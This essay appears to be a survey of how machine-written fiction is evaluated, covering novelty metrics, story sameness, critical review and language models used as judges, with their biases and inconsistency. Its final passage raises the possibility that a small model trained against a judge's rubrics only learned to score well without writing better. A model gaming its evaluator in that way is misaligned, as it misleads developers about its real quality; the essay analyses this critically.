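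The model writes single chapters from someone else's plot, so a rank of 99% doesn't mean it writes better than 99% of popular novelists. Lin and colleagues also say that using popular novels builds in human preference, but popularity affects only which novels are compared, not how they score. A novel with a million readers can rank below one with 11,000 if DeepSeek-V3 finds fewer metaphors in it. The scoring counts the frequency of sensory descriptions and both the quantity and quality of rhetorical devices, so a model can raise its score by adding a sensory detail and a simile to every paragraph. As a check, the researchers scored 25 novels that had won China's Mao Dun Literature Prize, and these scored high. This suggests that high scores are meaningful for human novels, but it doesn't show that a machine-written chapter with the same score is as good as a prize-winner's.

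Some researchers score machine-written fiction against human stories instead of ranking it by reader preference. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) decided against a large preference study because readers disagree so much that reliable results would have been too expensive. They had a model estimate how much suspense or humour a reader would feel at each point of a story, and scored machine-written continuations by how closely they followed the rise and fall in the human original. A comic routine with a joke in every line scores badly, probably rightly, but so would a continuation that was more suspenseful than the original.

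### Rebuilding a text from the web

The Creativity Index, by contrast, gives higher scores to texts that differ more from existing human writing. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* to test whether models' apparent creativity comes from the human writing they were trained on. A program rebuilds as much of a text as it can from strings of words already on the web, and the less it can rebuild, the higher the score.

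For a chosen length L, the program calculates a text's uniqueness, which is the share of its words that belong to no matching string of L or more words. Take a ten-word sentence whose first six words appear together on some website, while nothing else in it matches. At L = 5, six words are covered and four are not, so uniqueness is 0.4. It is 0.4 again at L = 6. At L = 7 the six-word string is too short to count, so uniqueness is 1. The index adds up these values over a range of lengths:

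0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.8

A sentence copied whole from the web would score 0 over the same lengths, and one with no matches would score 3. The program can also count close paraphrases as matches, to catch phrases a model has copied with a word or two changed.

Lu and colleagues measured originality by searching 900 million web documents for matching text. Professional and historical human authors scored 66.2% higher than models on average, a figure that includes a gap of 115.3% for speeches. For novels, the gap was 52.2% when only exact matches counted and 102.5% when paraphrases also counted. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made almost no difference. Preference training lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%, which fits the other evidence that it narrows what they write. The models were from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 era. Later models have learned from newer and private texts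 that the search doesn't cover, so they could copy from those texts and still look original.

Readers' taste doesn't affect the calculation, but taste came in when the researchers interpreted the results. They observed that Hemingway and Dickens scored highest among the human writers, "consistent with their levels of renown". If that agreement counts in the index's favour, the index is being judged by literary reputation, and a low score for a famous writer of plain, idiomatic prose would count against it.

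### Unusual wording and good writing

A string of random words would get a nearly perfect score on the index. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues examined more realistic cases in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) by having 26 professional writers judge short expressions in passages from *The New Yorker* and from language models. An expression counted as creative if a writer said it made sense by itself, fitted its context and seemed novel.

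Writers were slightly more likely to call an expression creative when its wording was unusual. They did so in about 9% of their ratings of the most unusual quarter of expressions, compared with about 7% of all ratings, so wording alone was a poor guide to their verdicts. Writers said that one line by GPT-5, in which someone says morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", did not fit its context. Another line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", consists of common word sequences, but a writer called it creative because it foreshadowed what was coming.

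These writers' judgements of novelty are less reliable than the reported agreement of 0.78 suggests. Saakyan and colleagues used a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. They chose it because ordinary kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is rare, which is a fair concern. But two judges who each picked 7% of expressions at random would agree about 87% of the time, mostly because both said no, and would score 0.74. The writers' ordinary kappa would be between 0.1 and 0.2. Even allowing for the problem with ordinary kappa, the writers still seldom agreed on which expressions were novel.

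The result is similar for whole stories. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the Creativity Index and people's ratings of creativity. Other automatic measures, including one that counts repeated sentence patterns, did little better. Readers tended to give slightly lower ratings to stories whose words were harder to predict. Noise in the ratings may partly explain the weak correlation, since readers agree so poorly. But a measure that barely predicts what readers find creative needs other evidence to support it.

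One remedy is to require quality as well. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines the two with a harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

When originality and quality are combined by their harmonic mean, gibberish with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 gets 0.18, while a text with 0.5 for each gets 0.5. This keeps random words from scoring well, but the quality score, which is half of the measure, comes from a model judge that estimates what users like.

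### The same story a thousand times

Originality can also mean that a writer's stories differ from one another. Suppose a model answers a thousand requests with versions of the same tale, in which a lonely lighthouse keeper finds a letter from his dead wife. A thousand judges each read one version, find it touching and fairly original, and give it 4 out of 5. The judges agree, and none of them is wrong about the story she read, but their average score doesn't show that the stories are nearly the same. More judges or a longer rubric wouldn't help, because someone has to compare the stories to find the repetition.

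Studies comparing machine-written stories find a great deal of repetition. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found that eleven words, including Elias, Elara, lighthouse and librarian, occurred in 88.3% of 20,000 stories by four current models. *Echoes in AI* (2025) reports that a model keeps repeating plot elements when it writes from the same prompt again, while many plot elements in human stories seldom or never appear in the models' versions. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports that Chinese models have their own formula, in which a hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs.

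In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) measured how similar stories were without asking anyone to judge creativity. Annotators read three stories written from the same Reddit prompt and chose which of the last two had a plot closer to the first. When the first story was by a model and the other two were by a person and a different model, annotators chose the model's story 91.1% of the time. When the first was by a person and the other two were by a model and a second person, they chose the model's story in 72.7% of judgements, though this figure comes from only eleven sets of stories.

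The second result makes sense if the machine stories lie near the middle of what people write. Two people's stories that are far out in different directions are both closer to the middle than to each other. An automated version of the comparison, which covered ten models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. Making the models' word choices more random and telling the models what to avoid did little to change it.

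Two annotators gave the same answer in 86% of these comparisons. If each chose the two candidates equally often, kappa is about 0.72, far higher than readers usually reach when judging quality. People evidently find it easier to say which plots are alike than which story is better. But their answers still depend on a decision about which similarities matter. A reader who cares most about voice could find two stories with the same plot completely different.

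In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas compared 60 people with 60 different models. Comparing many people with a single model may seem unfair, since a novelist who had to answer the same prompt twenty times would also repeat herself. Each person and model wrote a story of about five sentences around three given words. The models' stories still covered fewer themes, and the phrase "in the heart of the" turned up 33 times.

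In the same study, expert judges gave higher creativity ratings to stories that differed more from others based on the same words, whereas general readers gave these stories lower ratings. Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but exposure could also explain it. Each of the two experts rated 431 stories, while the general readers rated about 14 each, and people who read hundreds of similar stories are likely to tire of them, whether or not they have training. The experts also recognised machine authorship 94% of the time, which may have affected their ratings. Researchers could test the effect of exposure by giving some general readers hundreds of stories and some experts a dozen.

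Sameness among stories matters for creative quality, which includes originality, and for anyone who reads more than one story. It has little bearing on the literary quality of a single story, which is no worse to read because a thousand others resemble it. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved individual stories but made them more alike. Readers who voted on those stories one at a time would have approved of the help in each case.

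Judges can also rank a text highly while thinking it unoriginal. In *How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), 58 people, most with a background in creative writing or Japanese literature, ranked four endings for each of 25 Japanese stories. Endings that an author had written with GPT-4 ranked highest on average, but their narrow lead over the purely human endings could easily be chance. In focus groups afterwards, participants described the joint endings as polished and safe but lacking in originality. Only seven people took part, so the contrast between high rank and low originality is suggestive at best. The human endings drew both the warmest and the harshest responses, and the average ranks don't show this split.

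Developers can remove some kinds of repetition without reducing others. The method in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cuts the repetition of characters' names by 95%, but plots still converge when models write without a specific starting idea. A benchmark that counted names would show a large improvement, although readers would still get similar plots.

### Verdicts with reasons

A critic can notice things that a rubric doesn't list and a program can't count. In *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*, the writer Ozy Brennan reviewed the entries in a blind test in which readers voted on eight very short stories about demons. Professional authors wrote some of them and AI wrote the others. The voters' favourite, which was written by AI, opens with a demon at a bus stop, "idly licking the condensation as if tasting the air for secrets". The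 demon wears a second-hand suit the colour of overripe plums, with frayed cuffs and a tie "loosened like an afterthought".

Brennan thinks the story only looks well written. Its similes and images clash, and its details lead nowhere. It is unclear, for example, whether the demon is poor or whether afterthoughts are loose. When Brennan showed friends the opening, they immediately began to argue about what the demon was licking as if tasting the air. Brennan's objections to another machine story are simpler. A demon sits on a desk but bows so low that its tail sweeps letters to the floor, and it drinks from an ordinary teacup although it is the size of a teapot. A third story ends with a priest's message, "Don't pray. Fight.", as if he had finally overcome a reluctance to fight, though he was never reluctant.

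Some of these reasons are easier to check than others. Anyone can reread the third story and look for a moment when the priest hesitates. If there isn't one, the ending has a fault that most of the voters may have missed, as the crowd missed the taste of the key in Hume's barrel. The complaint about the plum-coloured suit is more open to dispute. An admirer could answer that the second-hand suit, frayed cuffs and loose tie suggest a shabby, worn-out demon, and that this is enough for two paragraphs. She could add that "as if" leaves open whether demons can taste secrets. Brennan might not be persuaded, but they would be arguing about the same words, which they couldn't do if each had only cast a vote.

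Critics still rely on taste when they decide how much a fault matters. Brennan can't see what is emphasised when the teapot-sized demon balances a biscuit on its nose, but allows the image because it is "sufficiently charming and whimsical". A reader who wasn't charmed would count it as another fault. Brennan also finds a fourth machine story boring, though its prose makes sense and its imagery of fire is well developed. Brennan supports this judgement by pointing to the stock plot, but no passage could prove the story boring to a reader who was gripped by it.

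The circumstances of reading also affect judgment. The twist in one of the human stories is that a girl has summoned a demon. Brennan thought the story perfectly fine but the twist flat, explaining that the prompt was "a demon" and seven demon stories had come before it. A reader who met the story in a magazine might have been surprised. A score alone would not have shown this, but because Brennan gave a reason, others can discount the criticism of the twist.

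Brennan wrote the review after the results were out and had quickly recognised the favourite's style as that of AI, so prejudice could have shaped the review. Brennan's other verdicts make this less likely. The only story Brennan called competently written was by a human, but Brennan ranked a machine story equal second and mocked two human entries, quoting one in which "the demon looked up, grimaced, and defecated".

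Brennan doubts that anyone who liked the winning story read it attentively. That claim is about the voters rather than the text, and researchers could test it by showing the objections to people who voted for the story, asking them to reread it, and counting how many change their minds. Since people may defer to a confident critic, another group should get equally confident objections that the text doesn't support. If only the sound objections changed votes, readers would have been checking the objections for themselves. A commenter on the review pointed out another weakness in the poll, which is that people who found the first two stories mediocre probably gave up and never voted.

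Giving reasons doesn't guarantee agreement. The newspaper critics whom Chong interviewed all supported their verdicts with evidence from the text and still contradicted one another. Argued criticism is also slow, and a developer can't commission an essay on each of ten thousand outputs. But judges can give both scores and reasons. The experts in the Torrance-based test had to justify all 2,016 of their answers, and one who failed a GPT-3.5 story for clichés cited its description of reality hitting a character "like a tidal wave". If two judges disagree about that story, a third can check the phrase, but only if researchers publish the reasons as well as the pass rates.

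### The standards compared

| Standard | What it measures | Who judges | Agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrance-based test | how many of 14 criteria a story meets | writers, teachers and literary agents | kappa 0.41 per question; correlation 0.69 for totals | agreement comes largely from the gap between published and machine stories |
| Pron rubric | attractiveness, originality and creativity | critics and scholars | none reported | counts enjoyment as part of creativity |
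| Ten-metric benchmark | structure, story elements and language in longer fiction | experienced literary readers | alpha 0.735 (English), 0.754 (Chinese) | human and machine stories differ in genre |
| WebNovelBench | rank among 4,000 popular web novels | a language model | no human judges | rewards dense description; top models all score about 99% |
| Creativity Index | how little of a text can be rebuilt from the web | a program | same result each time with the same web texts | gives nonsense a high score |
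| Plot comparison | which of two plots is closer to a third | trained annotators or a model | 86%, or a kappa of about 0.72 | doesn't measure quality |
| Argued criticism | merits and faults that a critic can point to | a critic, then anyone who checks the text | no single figure; critics often differ | slow, and readers weigh the same fault differently |

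## Can language models judge fiction more fairly than people?

A language model can score a story and explain the score in seconds, far faster than a critic can. Researchers therefore often use models instead of people as judges, as WebNovelBench does.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) includes the instructions researchers wrote for a Gemini model whose verdicts served as a training signal for story writing. Gemini reads a writing prompt and two stories, then chooses the better story based on fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance. It is told not to favour a story for being shorter, and to explain its choice briefly.

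Other judges score one story at a time. Tutone and colleagues, who collected human ratings of 200 stories on eleven qualities, told Llama 3.3 70B that it was an "objective text evaluator" and asked it for a score from 1 to 5, a short justification and a supporting excerpt. At first they asked for all eleven scores at once, but the scores rose and fell together, so they asked about each quality in a fresh conversation. The model then scored each quality without access to its other scores, which a human juror would remember.

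A language model seems to judge fiction without personal taste. It has no ties to the writers, doesn't get tired, and uses the same written criteria each time. Researchers can also correct some of its biases. For example, if it tends to pick the first story in a pair, they can show it each pair in both orders and average the results.

Criteria such as "imagery" and "tension" don't specify how much imagery is too much, or whether a tense story with flat prose is better than a beautifully written one in which little happens. A language model using these criteria settles such questions with whatever it learned in training. Whether or not it can enjoy a story, its judgments may consistently favor one kind of writing, which would affect a ranking just as a reader's taste would.

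### Perfect scores for machine-written stories

Tutone and colleagues' human readers saw little difference between stories from Reddit and stories by five recent models. Llama, which also judged the stories without labels, scored the machine-written ones higher on all eleven qualities. These are some of the average scores:

| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: machine stories |
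|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Llama gave every machine-written story a perfect score on six qualities, including creativity and originality. This is a ceiling effect, in which scores cluster at the top of a scale and no longer separate good from better. The five models that wrote the stories included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Llama's scores could not show which of the five was the most creative.

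Tutone and colleagues call this leaning "self-preference", but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is a preference for machine-written text in general. Llama's scores also suggest that it judges creativity differently from people. Readers' creativity ratings were most closely linked to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's were most closely linked to elaboration (richness of detail) and had no link to surprise. Llama also tended to give higher originality scores to stories whose words it could predict more easily.

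The human ratings are a weak basis for comparison. More than 90% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the researchers offered the human-written stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro. Many raters may therefore have judged Gemini's prose instead of the original author's, which could have hidden differences between the two sets of stories.

Each story also had only about 2.2 human ratings. Suppose two readers' ratings correlate at about .10, as the students' ratings did in Kaufman and colleagues' study. The earlier formula then gives an average of 2.2 ratings a reliability of about .20. Even a judge that matched the readers' shared opinion perfectly would correlate with that average at only about .44, or roughly .3 on Kendall's tau, the rank measure that Tutone and colleagues used. On the human stories, Llama reached a tau of .31 for elaboration, .23 for creativity and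 .01 for surprise. The first two figures are therefore not as poor as they look, but noisy human ratings can't explain why Llama gave every machine story full marks.

### Better or more creative?

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training barely strengthens a small model's preference for predictable prose when it acts as a judge. But training did make the judges less reliable when asked about creativity. The researchers tested whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every judge did when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", the untrained models still chose the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but all five trained versions failed. One chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". The others mostly chose whichever option came first. These models are far smaller than the ones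 developers now use as judges, but the test takes little effort, and anyone who asks a model to score creativity could run it first.

### Style before plot

A judge's bias may depend more on which parts of a story it values. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for such priorities by having models plan stories instead of writing or judging them. The researchers wrote 200 one-sentence constraints, 50 each on events, style, character and setting. Six models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, then chose 20 constraints for a story.

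The models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints. For every seven style constraints, they chose about five on setting and four each on events and character. When the researchers asked for creativity, the models chose fewer constraints on events and character and more on setting, often surreal or otherworldly places. The share of style constraints stayed about the same.

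Models may favor style because they pick what they can do well and are better at sentences than at plots. Jung and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 by asking it for either the constraints that would make the best story or those that would be easiest to follow. It chose style constraints 11% less often when asked for the easiest ones, which counts against that explanation, at least for this model.

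Jung and colleagues warn that the same priorities could bias models that act as judges. That is plausible but unproven, because choosing ingredients for a story is a different task from judging a finished one. Style constraints may also be easier to combine, since a story can be wry, tender and fragmented at once but has room for only a few turning points. Without novelists' choices from the same list, we can't tell whether seven out of twenty is a lot.

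### Does a model favour its own work?

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) tested self-preference with the same 200 constraints. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 constraints. All ten then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made them. The selections contained no prose by the models, so a judge couldn't recognise its own style.

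Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the others. The gap was 0.86 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of the same two scores. The average self-preference was then close to zero.

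The adjustment estimates quality from the judges' own scores, so if all ten models overvalue the same kind of story, it counts that shared preference as quality. The result is good evidence that these models don't specially favour their own choices, but it can't rule out a preference they have in common, such as Llama's preference for machine-written stories.

In a second experiment, the researchers labeled the selections shown to each judge as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of their actual source. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, by 0.43 points on average. Human readers also change their ratings when they are told who wrote a story, so hiding authorship is as important with model judges as with human ones.

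Removing the label may not be enough, because current models can often recognise a company's prose without one. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, they can sometimes also name the author of a human text. A model judge may therefore identify whose work it is reading when a person would not. Recognising its own company's prose does not necessarily mean favouring it, however. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had judges from three model families compare pieces of feedback on stories, and the effects were tiny compared with Llama's perfect scores. Two judges chose their own family's feedback more often than the other judges did, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and the third chose its own 2.8 points less often.

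### The same ten stories, seven times

A judge with no personal taste should at least give the same verdict twice. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) had six models rank ten Japanese science fiction stories, in English translation, in seven separate sessions on one day. Otsuka instructed the models to act as literary critics and score each story out of 100 for structure, originality, emotional and aesthetic effect, and overall quality, with no ties.

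| Model | Consistency over seven sessions (alpha) | Average rank correlation between two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | .96 | .83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .89 | .55 |
| OpenAI o3 | .81 | .40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | .69 | .28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .35 | .10 |

The Cronbach's alpha values in the first column overstate how consistent the models are from one session to the next, because they estimate the reliability of all seven sessions combined. A single ranking from Claude Sonnet 4 correlates at only .55 with its next one, and Gemini's rankings were nearly unrelated across sessions.

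NotebookLM gave identical scores every time, but Otsuka acknowledges that Google's system may have just reused a stored answer. Even genuine consistency wouldn't make the scores right. Grok 3 was almost as consistent, yet Otsuka's analysis places the two models' scores along separate dimensions, which suggests that their rankings had little in common. If two highly consistent judges rank the same stories differently, they can't both be measuring a single thing called quality.

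Otsuka sorted the 42 sets of scores into five patterns and compared them to schools of criticism. Grok 3's seven sets all fell into one pattern, consistent with a single school. Claude Sonnet 4's and o3's were spread over several, which makes these models harder to trust as judges, like a critic who changed schools between readings on the same day. The number five is partly a choice, since four patterns fitted the scores about as well.

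The stories may explain some of the inconsistency. Otsuka wrote them with help from ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so they may have been close in merit. The ban on ties then forced the models to separate stories they might otherwise have scored equally. No people ranked the stories, so we don't know whether human readers would have been more consistent.

### How well do judges match people?

The usual defence of a model judge is that it agrees with human verdicts. *Beyond Correctness*, the ByteDance study in which standard reward models did barely better than guessing, also tested 14 general-purpose models as judges. They averaged 53.9%, hardly an improvement. The study's suggestion that judging creative writing may require reasoning rests largely on the best of three reward models that reason before they choose. The table gives all three and some of the general-purpose judges:

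| Judge | English fiction | All English texts | All Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reward model) | 89.6% | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B (reward model) | 58.6% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B (reward model) | 57.4% | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 71.0% | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 60.1% | 61.0% | 56.0% |
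| OpenAI o3, with reasoning | 46.7% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

All three reward models reason before they judge, so reasoning can't explain why the best one did better than the others. It didn't help the general-purpose judges either, and Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, beat Claude 4 Opus and o3. On the 600 Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42%, below the range of about 46% to 54% that guessing would give. Unless the researchers counted unusable answers as errors, o3 chose the text that the annotators had rated lower more often than the one they had rated higher.

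In this table, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with at least two of three trained annotators. A judge that scored 100% would have learned those annotators' standard, including any prejudice they shared. Similarly, a judge that does well on LitBench has learned what Reddit users upvote, and one that does well on StoryRMB has partly learned to identify the human-written story. If people vote for what they enjoy, a judge trained to match their votes predicts enjoyment, even if its explanations sound impartial.

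### A judge that agreed with readers, then stopped

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how a judge that agrees with people about one set of stories can disagree with them about another. The researchers built a judge from Llama and Qwen models to score stories on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. They chose the combination that best matched earlier human ratings, with a correlation of 0.644. They then gave it 60 new pairs of stories. The two stories in each pair shared a premise, but one was written by a model trained to reason (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other by a model without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). Seven students of English or psychology judged the same pairs blind.

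| Pairs | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Despite the striking gap between them, readers' votes and the judge's verdicts aren't directly comparable. If GPT-5's story were slightly better in every pair and readers noticed this 62% of the time, GPT-5 would get 62% of the votes, while a judge that always noticed would choose it in 100% of pairs. The actual results were almost exactly the same as these. The DeepSeek pairs are harder to explain this way, because readers leaned towards the story that the judge nearly always rejected, but with only 140 votes, that lean could be chance.

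So the judge may have detected a real difference more clearly than the readers did, or it may have responded to something superficial. Sentence length is a good candidate. A shorter September version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* reports a correlation of −0.70 between a story's average sentence length and the judge's engagement score, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. The readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. If sentence length is the explanation, the judge applied the readers' mild preference almost without exception.

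The judge's consistency did not reveal this. All five of its versions favoured the reasoning models, whereas any two readers agreed on only 53.8% of choices. Researchers who used the five versions as a jury, hoping their quirks would cancel out, would have got a nearly unanimous result and could easily have mistaken it for proof.

The earlier match with human ratings did not reveal this problem either, because it came from stories that differed widely in quality, on which people had also agreed well. Hume's comparison of Ogilby and Milton involves a similarly wide gap. A judge that can tell those two poets apart may still be no help in comparing stories that two strong models write from the same premise.

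### Where model judges do well

Some model judges match people closely. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people judging 100 samples agreed with one another 91.6% of the time, and the model's verdicts matched their combined verdict 89.9% of the time. But the questions were mostly about features a reader can identify in the text, such as whether a story was complete, followed its prompt or belonged to a certain genre. A model may well be the better judge of such features, since it costs less and boredom doesn't affect its judgments.

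*Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) reports a high reliability of 0.83 for ratings of overall quality when Gemini 2.5 Pro joined three human raters of short stories based on Persian proverbs. That figure is for the whole panel of four and implies a correlation of about 0.55 between any two members, about the same as between two of the professional writers in Kaufman and colleagues' study. Gemini therefore seems to have worked well as one rater among four. This is a more modest role than replacing the three human raters, whose scores could still outweigh any bias in Gemini's.

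Developers in late 2026 already rely on model judges without such a panel. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, to continue stories according to a set of rubrics. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, Qwen's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. Claude 5 Opus scored 6.8, and the score for human continuations was set at 10.

The small model may now continue stories better than Claude 5 Opus, or it may only have learned to write what scores well on the rubrics. GPT-5.6's judgments can't show which, because it applied the same rubrics. To find out, the researchers would need to ask readers who have never seen the rubrics which model's continuations they enjoyed more and, separately, which were better written.
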